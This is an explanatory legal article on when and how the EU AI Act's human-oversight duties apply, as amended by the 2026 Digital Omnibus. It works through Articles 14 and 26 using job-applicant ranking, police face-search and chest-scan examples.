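# Human oversight under the EU AI Act: when the duties apply, what counts as adequate, and who checks

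## How the AI Act works and whom it binds

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, though many of its duties, including human oversight, start later. A company that builds AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, must design it so that people can follow what it does, understand its output, and overrule it or switch it off. The organisation that uses the system must assign suitable people to oversee it.

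The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, revised the proposal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they also added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In July 2026 they amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". According to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. It moved the start of the oversight duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and changed several definitions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act as it now reads.

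### The product-safety method

The AI Act divides the work of regulation between legislators, engineers and inspectors, as the EU has long done for goods such as toys and lifts.

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. Article 15, for instance, demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Experts in the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC then work out the detail at the Commission's request. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the law sets out what a high-risk system must satisfy, while standards define concrete ways to satisfy it. Once the Commission has cited such a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start from the assumption that its system meets the requirements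 the standard covers.

Before the system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements. Depending on the system, either the company itself or an independent body does the assessment. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, takes legal responsibility for it, and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on chargers and toys. Once the system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can examine it and order changes or withdrawal.

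One difficulty in applying this method to AI is that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A load test can show that a lift is unsafe, but it is much less clear what test would show that a hiring tool respects the right to equal treatment. The Joint Research Centre counts fundamental rights among the new elements that writers of risk-management standards must add to the product-safety model. The Act's general wording therefore leaves more open for AI than it would for a lift, including what counts as "effective" human oversight.

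### Providers and deployers

Three systems serve as examples. An employer buys software that scores job applications and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter works down the list. A police force uses software to compare a face from recorded camera footage with a database of photographs. The software returns likely matches, and an officer decides which to pursue. In a hospital, software marks suspicious spots on chest scans, which a radiologist then reads.

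The company behind each product is its *provider*. Article 3 defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The employer, the police force and the hospital are *deployers* because they use an AI system under their own authority, for something other than a private, non-professional purpose. The recruiter, the officer and the radiologist do the overseeing but are neither providers nor deployers. The organisation that employs them has the legal duty to choose suitable people for the task.

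Most of the duties fall on the provider. It must meet the technical requirements, put the system through its conformity assessment, keep the documentation for ten years, and correct or withdraw a system that doesn't comply. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign human oversight, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months where it controls them. An employer must tell its workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system on them.

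The Act covers foreign providers that sell into the EU, and foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used there. A recruitment agency on another continent that uses AI to rank candidates for a job in Lyon would probably be covered. The Act does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

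An organisation can also be both provider and deployer, or move from one role to the other. A police force whose own engineers write its face-search software is both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A deployer can also become a provider without writing any code. For example, the employer might rank applicants with an ordinary chatbot that nobody has classified as high-risk, instead of the specialist product. Under Article 25, this changes the chatbot's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, so the employer takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must normally help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. If it did, the employer could have to give the authorities a full account of a system whose inner workings it has no right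 to see.

### From prohibited practices to everything else

The Act sorts AI by risk, which Article 3 defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, shows this as a pyramid with four levels.

The top category contains nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and scraping face images from the internet to build a recognition database. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. One of the older prohibitions comes close to the police example. It bars police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification (systems that pick people out of a live crowd) in publicly accessible spaces, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or averting a terrorist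 attack. The ban does not cover searching recorded footage afterwards, which is legally a different activity.

The next level is high-risk systems, which the Act permits on certain conditions. One of these is human oversight under Article 14, a requirement that applies only to high-risk systems.

Below them, Article 50 imposes transparency duties. The provider of a chatbot must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, and people who publish deep fakes must disclose them as such. The pyramid is a little misleading here, since these duties can also apply to high-risk systems.

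All other AI systems are largely unregulated, and the Joint Research Centre puts most AI systems in this group. Providers and deployers do have one light duty at every risk level, which is to support the "AI literacy" of their staff, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Until the 2026 amendment, they had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new wording adds that they do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

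The Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter, outside the pyramid of risk levels. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. The provider of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale damage. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The provider must also evaluate such a model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents,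 and protect the model against theft and attack.

Article 14 applies to the finished AI system, of which a model is one component. If the applicant-ranking tool runs on a large language model, the tool needs human oversight because it is a high-risk system. The Act's chapter on models does not require human oversight for the language model itself.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* begins with two checks: whether the product is an AI system, and what purpose its provider has specified. An AI system must *infer* from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content, which excludes much ordinary software. The specified purpose includes what the provider says in sales brochures, as well as in the instructions and technical documentation, so a provider cannot advertise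 a tool as a way to find the best candidates and then describe it to the authorities as a filing aid.

**Annex I** lists existing EU laws on regulated products. A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The chest-scan software is high-risk by this route because it is a medical device, the EU's medical devices regulation is on the list, and in this example it is one of the devices that an outside body must assess under that regulation.

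The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger any of these. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the old definition risked covering more systems than the danger justified. A feature that only saves electricity in a hospital scanner should now fall outside the definition, provided its failure would hurt nobody. The change does not affect the chest-scan software, because it qualifies as a product in its own right.

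Annex I also has two sections. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, but are meant to reach those in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, later through the law of each sector. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also required the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where Section A laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that particular requirements can be limited for those products. Human oversight is among the requirements that can be limited, so the chest-scan provider's duty could still be narrowed before it applies.

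**Annex III** lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The applicant-ranking tool falls under employment, which includes systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cite tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as an example, and extend the area to freelancers and platform workers.

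The police system falls under biometrics, even though the police use it. The law-enforcement area covers other systems, such as polygraphs and tools that assess the risk of reoffending. Remote biometric identification has its own entry under biometrics, which excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates. This matters because biometrics is the only one of the eight areas in which the Act currently provides for assessment by an outside body.

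Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for an assessment that somebody else makes. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The ranking tool almost certainly does not, because the exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their personal data is close to a textbook case of profiling. A provider that uses the exemption decides for itself that its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to an authority on request.

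Under the draft guidelines, a deployer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by pointing to the person who takes the final decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reads them to mean that a hiring system may be high-risk even where a recruiter formally decides, if its output heavily influences who advances. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports a stricter version, in which human involvement is irrelevant and only the intended purpose counts. The text of Article 6 is compatible with both, because a system's purpose puts it on the high-risk list and its influence on the decision matters only for the exemption. Article 6 required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* shows that the draft was still open for comments until 23 July.

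### What a high-risk system must satisfy

Whichever route a system takes, the same seven articles set out the technical requirements:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies, reduces and tests for risks throughout the system's life.
- Article 10, data: training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: before sale, the provider compiles a file that demonstrates compliance.
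- Article 12, record-keeping: the system logs events automatically.
- Article 13, information for deployers: the instructions for use explain what the system can do, how accurate it is and how to oversee it.
- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system performs reliably and withstands errors and attacks.

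Article 14 would be hard to satisfy without Articles 13 and 15. A radiologist who does not know how often the software misses a tumour is poorly placed to overrule it, and that figure comes from the work under those two articles.

In all three examples a person sees the system's output before a decision is made, but that alone may not be adequate oversight. The recruiter may read every application or accept the ranking at a glance, and the officer may study the two faces or simply trust the match. What makes oversight adequate, and who decides whether it is: the company that sells the system, an independent assessor, or a public authority that checks later?

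## Which duties apply when

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. Its human oversight duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the applicant-ranking tool and the police system, and on 2 August 2028 for the chest-scan software. Some products that reach the market before those dates will stay exempt for years afterwards, and a few may never have to comply.

The AI Act was designed to start in stages. Article 113 sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026, with some exceptions earlier and others later. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the provision, lists the original exceptions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the 2026 amendment, contains the current ones.

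| Date | Original timetable | Current timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, prohibited practices | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models, rules on notified bodies, supervisory structures, most penalties | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | All remaining rules except those for Annex I products, so including human oversight for Annex III uses | All remaining rules except the postponed high-risk rules; includes the transparency duties in Article 50 and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
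| 2 December 2026 | Nothing | Ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; generative systems sold before 2 August 2026 must mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex I products; general-purpose models from before August 2025 must comply | Only the deadline for older general-purpose models remains |
| 2 December 2027 | Nothing | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as the ranking tool and the police system |
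| 2 August 2028 | Nothing | High-risk rules for Annex I products, such as the chest-scan software |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | Unchanged |

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III uses and twelve months for Annex I products. The 2030 date predates the amendment and appears in both the old and the new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

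### How the delay came about

The high-risk rules depend on groundwork by the standards bodies, the Commission and the member states, and much of it was late. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines for the harmonised standards. According to the amendment's recitals (its explanatory preamble), the member states were also slow to set up supervisory authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. A company selling the ranking tool in August 2026 would have had to decide for itself what "effective" oversight required, and the authority responsible for checking that decision might not yet have been set up.

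The European Commission asked companies and others about their difficulties through a public consultation, a "reality check" and a panel of smaller firms. It concluded that the problems "could jeopardise the effective entry into application of key provisions". *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), by the EU's data protection authorities, describes the postponement the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The high-risk rules would start for providers of Annex III systems six months after the Commission formally decided that standards, guidance and other support were adequate, and for providers of Annex I systems twelve months after. If the Commission never made that decision, the rules would still start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

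The Parliament and the Council dropped the link to readiness and turned the two backstop dates into fixed ones. Companies can now plan for known dates, but they also get the longest delay possible under the Commission's proposal, because the link could only have brought the start forward. Had the Commission declared the standards ready on 1 October 2026, the ranking tool's provider would have had to comply from 1 April 2027. It is hard to say how much the change harmed the people these systems are used to assess, because the standards might not have been ready much sooner anyway.

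The amendment entered into force only six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III uses would otherwise have started. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its first set of amendments on 26 March and replaced them on 16 June with a text agreed with the Council of the EU. The two institutions had been expected to agree in late April, but they could not settle their differences over Annex I, the list of product laws. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July.

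### What the data protection authorities objected to

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted their joint opinion on 20 January 2026. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Both bodies accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control. But they worried about what might happen to people's fundamental rights during the delay, given how fast AI changes.

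The EDPB and EDPS asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The case for this is fairly strong, because an employer needs no technical standard to tell its staff that it is using a high-risk system on them. The legislators nevertheless postponed all the duties in the first three sections of the high-risk chapter together. They argued in the recitals that starting without standards and authorities would have raised the cost of compliance too much. That is a reasonable argument for delaying the technical requirements, but it does not explain why a simple notice to employees also had to wait.

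On other points, the authorities got more of what they wanted. They had doubted whether a "moveable deadline" was compatible with legal certainty, and the final text sets fixed dates instead.

The EDPB and EDPS also opposed the Commission's proposal to abolish the duty to register Annex III systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3). In their press release, they warned that abolition would encourage providers to claim the exemption wrongly to avoid public scrutiny (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The joint opinion also cites the Commission's own estimate that at most 1,485 companies would each save €100, or €148,500 a year in total.

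The legislators kept the register but removed two items from each entry, the list of countries where the system is on sale and the short summary of why the provider considers it harmless. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, as the list of registration data in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. An employer looking up a CV-sorting program could see that the provider claims a "narrow procedural task", but would have to ask the provider for the reasons. In the recitals, the legislators call the shorter entry more proportionate, but if a whole registration costs about €100, leaving out two items can't save much.

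The authorities objected unsuccessfully to the exemption for systems already on the market. They had opposed it since 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and the postponement widened it.

### The exemption for older systems

Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system from the AI Act if it was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers. If the ranking tool is exempt, the employer has no duty under the Act to assign anyone to oversee it. The only rules that Article 111(2) expressly keeps in force for exempt systems are the prohibitions in Article 5.

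Whether software is exempt depends largely on what counts as the same system. The amendment's recitals explain that the exemption applies to a "type and model". If a provider lawfully sold even one unit in the EU before the cut-off, it may keep selling units of that type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

Suppose the provider sells the ranking tool only to private employers and makes its first sale in **June 2026**. The tool is exempt, and it would also have been exempt under the original law, which set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The same version is still exempt if an employer buys it in 2029.

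If the provider first sells the tool in **November 2027**, the amendment exempts the tool, because a sale to even one customer before 2 December 2027 is enough. Under the original law, the provider would have had to comply from the first day.

The duties apply to a tool first sold in January 2028. The provider must build in the means of human oversight, complete the conformity assessment and register the tool before selling it, and each employer that uses it must assign suitable people to oversee it. A rival tool that does the same job, perhaps less well, could still be on sale without meeting any of these requirements because it came out two months earlier.

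A **redesign in 2029** can end the exemption for the two earlier tools, but only if the change is significant. Recital 177 of the original Act, as reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines that as a change which the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and which either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition fits exempt tools badly. An exempt tool has never been through a conformity assessment, so no change can have been foreseen in one. It may also never have complied with the requirements, so it is odd to ask whether a change affects its compliance. It is probably more sensible to ask whether the change affects something the requirements protect, such as accuracy or the recruiter's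 ability to overrule the ranking.

On that approach, replacing the model that scores the applicants would almost certainly be a significant change, because the new model would make different mistakes and recruiters would have to learn to catch them. A new colour scheme would not be significant. Routine retraining on recent applications is harder to classify, and the provider is the first to judge it. The recitals are a little stricter than Article 111, because they allow further sales while the design remains "unchanged", whereas the article requires a "significant" change before the Act applies. The article is the binding text, so minor updates should not bring a system under the Act.

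The exemption in Article 111(2) gives providers a reason to get one unit onto the market before December 2027 and then leave its design unchanged. It could even discourage better oversight, because a provider that added a screen explaining each score, with an easy way to reject it, might make its product subject to all the high-risk requirements. The argument for the exemption is that companies need legal certainty and that their customers should not lose systems they already depend on. The exemption should also cover fewer systems over time, since few software companies can sell the same version for many years, but Article 111(2) sets no final date for private employers.

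The cut-off for Annex I products is less clear, because Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", the chapter on high-risk systems, and parts of that chapter start on different dates. The recitals refer instead to the date on which the "relevant provisions" apply, which suggests 2 August 2028 for the chest-scan software. If so, its cut-off has moved by two years, although the high-risk rules for such products moved by only one. Under the original law, a chest-scan product first sold in March 2027 would have come after the August 2026 cut-off and had to comply from August 2027. It is now exempt until it is significantly redesigned.

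Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A police force that buys its face-search software in 2026 could use it for almost four years before Article 14 applies. The deadline may not cover a ranking tool sold to both companies and city councils, because Article 111 leaves open whether such a tool is "intended to be used by public authorities". Components of certain large EU databases for policing, migration and border control, such as the Schengen Information System, have a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

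### A gap in the wording of Article 113

The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements (including human oversight), and the duties of providers and deployers. The postponement does not cover Section 5, on standards, conformity assessment and registration, or the later chapter on monitoring systems after sale. Those parts have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date.

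The original wording was broader. For Annex I products, it postponed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", a phrase that would also have covered conformity assessment and monitoring. The new wording omits that phrase. Read in isolation, it seems to mean that the provider of the ranking tool has had to assess and register its product since August 2026, sixteen months before the requirements for that assessment apply.

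That reading is wrong because Section 5 imposes its duties on providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. The definitions in Article 3 have applied since February 2025, but they do not define "high-risk AI system", so they cannot stand in for Article 6.

A provider would also have no requirements in force to assess its system against. Under Annex VI, in Osborne Clarke's copy, a provider that assesses itself checks its quality management against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements in Section 2, both of which are postponed. Registration requires a copy of the declaration of conformity, which the provider can sign only after the assessment. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the start date, unless they later change significantly, so a duty to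 register them in 2026 would contradict that exemption.

The same reasoning applies to the duties to monitor a high-risk system after sale and to report serious incidents. The amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, a deadline that would make little sense if providers already needed those plans.

Article 86, in the monitoring chapter, is a harder case. It gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer makes certain decisions about them based on a high-risk system "listed in Annex III". An applicant rejected in December 2026 might argue that Annex III lists tools that rank applicants, that Article 86 has applied since August, and that an explanation does not depend on any missing standard. The employer would reply that a listed system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which does not apply yet. The employer has the better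 argument, because the amendment refers to systems "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(2) and Annex III". The legislators could have avoided the dispute by keeping the phrase about corresponding obligations.

The parts of these chapters that do not depend on a system being high-risk can operate now. Market surveillance authorities can act against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency duties, and people can complain to them. The Commission can request standards and cite them. The amendment also requires it to request, "without undue delay", standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the Annex I product laws together. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices and other Annex I products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

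Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, also remains in force. It is in one of the postponed sections, but Article 113 expressly excludes it from the delay.

### What binds in December 2026

The closest thing to a binding oversight duty today applies to police use of live biometric identification. Police may use it only for the few purposes that Article 5 allows, and only where national law permits. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use, although in urgent cases the police may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely because the system produced a match.

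Article 5 also requires the police force to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 and to register the live system in the EU database under Article 49. Article 27 is in one of the postponed sections, but Article 5 makes the assessment a condition of live use, so the police should have to complete it now. The registration duty also has effect before the high-risk classification applies.

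The postponed rules include those for searching recorded footage, as in the police example. Until they apply, the AI Act requires an officer to have more than a face match before acting if the match comes from live footage, but not if it comes from a recording. Data protection law still applies in both cases.

For the employer and the hospital, the main duty already in force is AI literacy under Article 4, which has applied since 2 February 2025 but was weakened by the amendment. The Commission had wanted to replace the duty on companies with a duty on itself and the member states to "encourage" them. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would undermine the purpose of the rule, and proposed that regulators issue guidance to help companies comply. The final text is a compromise that keeps the duty on providers and deployers but requires them only to support their staff's AI literacy, no longer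 to ensure a sufficient level of it.

The legislators' reason, given in the recitals, is that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies in particular. The measures must still take account of what staff already know, the setting in which they use the system, and the people they use it on. An employer that gives its recruiters a short course on the mistakes the ranking tool tends to make would probably comply. The employer is not in breach merely because one recruiter learns little from the course. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

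The change matters more because of the delay, since the stricter duty to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority is in the postponed Section 3. Until December 2027, Article 4 is the only provision of the AI Act that requires the employer to address whether its recruiters understand the tool.

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems that generate text, images, sound or video had until 2 December to start marking the output. The extra time did not extend to the other transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Since August, a company that supplies a chatbot for first job interviews has therefore had to make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine, but no one yet has to oversee how the chatbot judges them.

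Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported at the time that providers of models already on the market had until 2027 to comply. The provider of a ranking tool that runs on a language model will need the documentation these duties require so that it can tell employers how far to trust the scores.

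## What the Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 governs how providers design high-risk systems for human oversight, and Article 26 governs how deployers oversee their use. The 2026 amendment postponed both articles without changing their wording.

### Article 14 as a design rule

Paragraph 1 of the current *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", meaning the screens, alerts and controls a person uses to operate the system. A yearly audit of the applicant-ranking tool would not be enough on its own, because somebody has to be able to oversee the tool while recruiters are using it. The overseers must also be "natural persons", so a second program that checks the scores may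 help a recruiter but can't replace one.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For the ranking tool, the main risk is discrimination. Article 14 is not meant to help the employer find the best candidate, so a recruiter who corrects only the scores that would make the company miss a good hire does not fulfil its purpose.

The aim covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that misuse is by definition a use outside the purpose the provider specified. A provider may sell the ranking tool as an aid to recruiters who read every application. But any provider could foresee that some recruiters will read only the top of the list, so it must design for them too.

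Paragraph 2 also emphasizes risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. This suggests that oversight is required in addition to those measures. A provider could not excuse a badly tested model by saying that a recruiter will look at the results.

Under paragraph 3, the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A tool that only sorts applications leaves rejections to a recruiter. A tool that also emails rejections to the bottom half of the list acts with more autonomy, so the provider should probably add a safeguard, such as a delay in which a recruiter can check the rejections. Context matters because a recruiter choosing among twelve colleagues knows more about the candidates than one choosing among 4,000 strangers.

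Paragraph 3 then allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a function that flags uncertain scores, or instruct the employer to read every application in the bottom tenth of the ranking. Either way, the provider has to identify the measure before sale, so it cannot leave employers to work out their own oversight. But on its face, paragraph 3 lets a provider rely on an instruction even where it could have built a safeguard, as long as the instruction is suitable and the interface still meets paragraph 1.

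### What the recruiter must be able to do

Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act doesn't apply the list to particular products, so applying it to the ranking tool is a matter of interpretation. The example assumes that an employer has 400 applications for one job and can interview 20 people.

The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. For a tool that scores job applicants, the provider could explain what the score predicts (perhaps which applicants past recruiters invited to interview), give error rates for different groups, and name the kinds of CV that the tool scores unreliably, such as those with foreign qualifications. A claim of "94% accuracy" would not be enough, because the recruiter could not tell what the tool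 is accurate at. The recruiter also needs to be able to monitor scores across the whole list of applicants. If an update starts to lower the scores of everyone with a career break, each low score may look plausible when viewed alone.

The system must also enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. A warning that recruiters dismiss on their first day probably does not meet this requirement, because the awareness has to last. The tool could instead show them real examples of wrong scores from time to time, or ask them to record their own view of some applications before the score appears. This is still the weakest safeguard of the five abilities, because the Act requires only awareness of the bias, and a recruiter who is aware of it may still rely too much on the scores.

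The person overseeing the system must also be able to interpret its output correctly. If an applicant scores 82, the recruiter needs to know whether that is a probability, a percentile or a number of points, and whether the difference between 82 and 79 is meaningful. A provider could show a margin of error and the parts of the application that most affected the score. Plain green and red labels would probably not meet this requirement, because they make an uncertain estimate look like a definite pass or fail. A fluent explanation that does not reflect how the tool reached the score might be worse, because it gives the recruiter a reason to stop checking the score.

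The overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter, for example, should be able to open the applications unranked, move somebody from place 312 to the shortlist, and take back a rejection. A tool that displays only the top 50 would not allow this, because the recruiter cannot overrule a score on an application that never appears. The case is less clear if the recruiter can accept the ranking with one click but needs a written justification and a manager's approval for every departure from it. The recruiter can still override the ranking, but the design discourages it, and the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 gives an authority some basis to object.

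Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". For the ranking tool, this would presumably mean that no more rejections go out, all 400 applications remain available, and the employer can continue by hand. Closing the tool's window would not count as stopping it if it kept sending emails.

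### The employer's side

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives its full text. Paragraph 1 requires the employer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the provider's instructions. Paragraph 2 requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

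A competent overseer of the ranking tool would need to understand both recruitment and the tool. An experienced recruiter may not know why a model scores career breaks badly, and an engineer may not recognise a strong application. Training would have to cover this tool and its known errors. Authority means that the recruiter can depart from the ranking without first persuading the manager who bought the tool. Support is the vaguest of the four, but it should at least include time. A recruiter with two hours for 400 applications has 18 seconds for each, which is too short for even a well-trained recruiter to review it.

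McClune (2026) complains in an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how to do the job, and argues that the person who overrides a system is penalized for it. The complaint about vagueness is slightly overstated, because Article 26 gives criteria for choosing the overseer. But it names no job title, qualification, caseload or minimum hours, and it doesn't expressly protect a recruiter whose overrides slow down hiring. The criterion of "authority" may cover that case, on the view that a person who gets into trouble for using a power doesn't really have it.

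The employer must monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when recruiters follow those instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. This duty falls on the organisation and is separate from the individual recruiter's ability to stop the tool. The employer must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. For example, it may have written the job criteria that the tool scores against, and careless criteria can produce bad rankings even if the model is sound.

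Article 27 also requires public bodies and certain private deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, including a description of how they will implement human oversight. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template that these deployers will have to use. A police force has to complete the assessment, but an ordinary private employer generally does not. For the ranking tool, therefore, normally only the provider has to document oversight in advance, and the provider is not present when recruiters use the tool.

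### When each side relies on the other

Suppose the provider writes in its instructions that "a qualified recruiter must review each score before any decision". It builds little else to support oversight because it expects the recruiters to review scores carefully. The employer gives its recruiters a short course and assigns them to oversee the tool, assuming from the CE mark that the tool would flag a doubtful score. But the tool flags nothing, and the recruiters, who have 18 seconds for each application, approve nearly everything.

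The provider identified a measure for the deployer to implement, as Article 14(3)(b) allows. The employer assigned trained people and, at least formally, followed the instructions. But nobody has checked whether a recruiter working under this arrangement would catch a discriminatory score.

The text gives an authority some grounds to challenge both the provider and the employer. A measure that the provider leaves to the deployer must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", and close reading of every application is hardly appropriate if the provider markets the tool as a way to avoid it. The employer, as deployer, must support the people it assigns to oversight, not just name them. Article 26(3) weakens this duty a little by preserving the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures. The employer could argue that this freedom covers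 staffing levels, but the same paragraph leaves other legal duties intact, and a freedom to decide how to implement the measures should not extend to making them impossible.

A provider could close much of the gap by writing instructions specific enough to show whether an employer has followed them. "Allow at least three minutes for each application, and check every month how often recruiters change the ranking" gives the employer a figure to plan around and the authority something to inspect, while "Review each score" is too vague to do either. Article 14 doesn't expressly require that precision, and the provider has a commercial reason to avoid it. At three minutes each, 400 applications take 20 hours to review, and a customer who reads that may question how much work the tool saves.

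### Oversight and three ideas that resemble it

Article 14 does not generally require a "human in the loop", which usually means a person who takes part in each decision before it takes effect, although people often use the term as another name for oversight. A tool could reject applicants automatically while a specialist monitors the results, reverses individual rejections and can halt the process. This might satisfy Article 14 if the risks were low enough, though that would be hard to show for hiring. A recruiter who approves each ranking without understanding it is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Having a human in the loop also does not exempt a system from the high-risk rules. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that oversight is a condition a high-risk system must meet.

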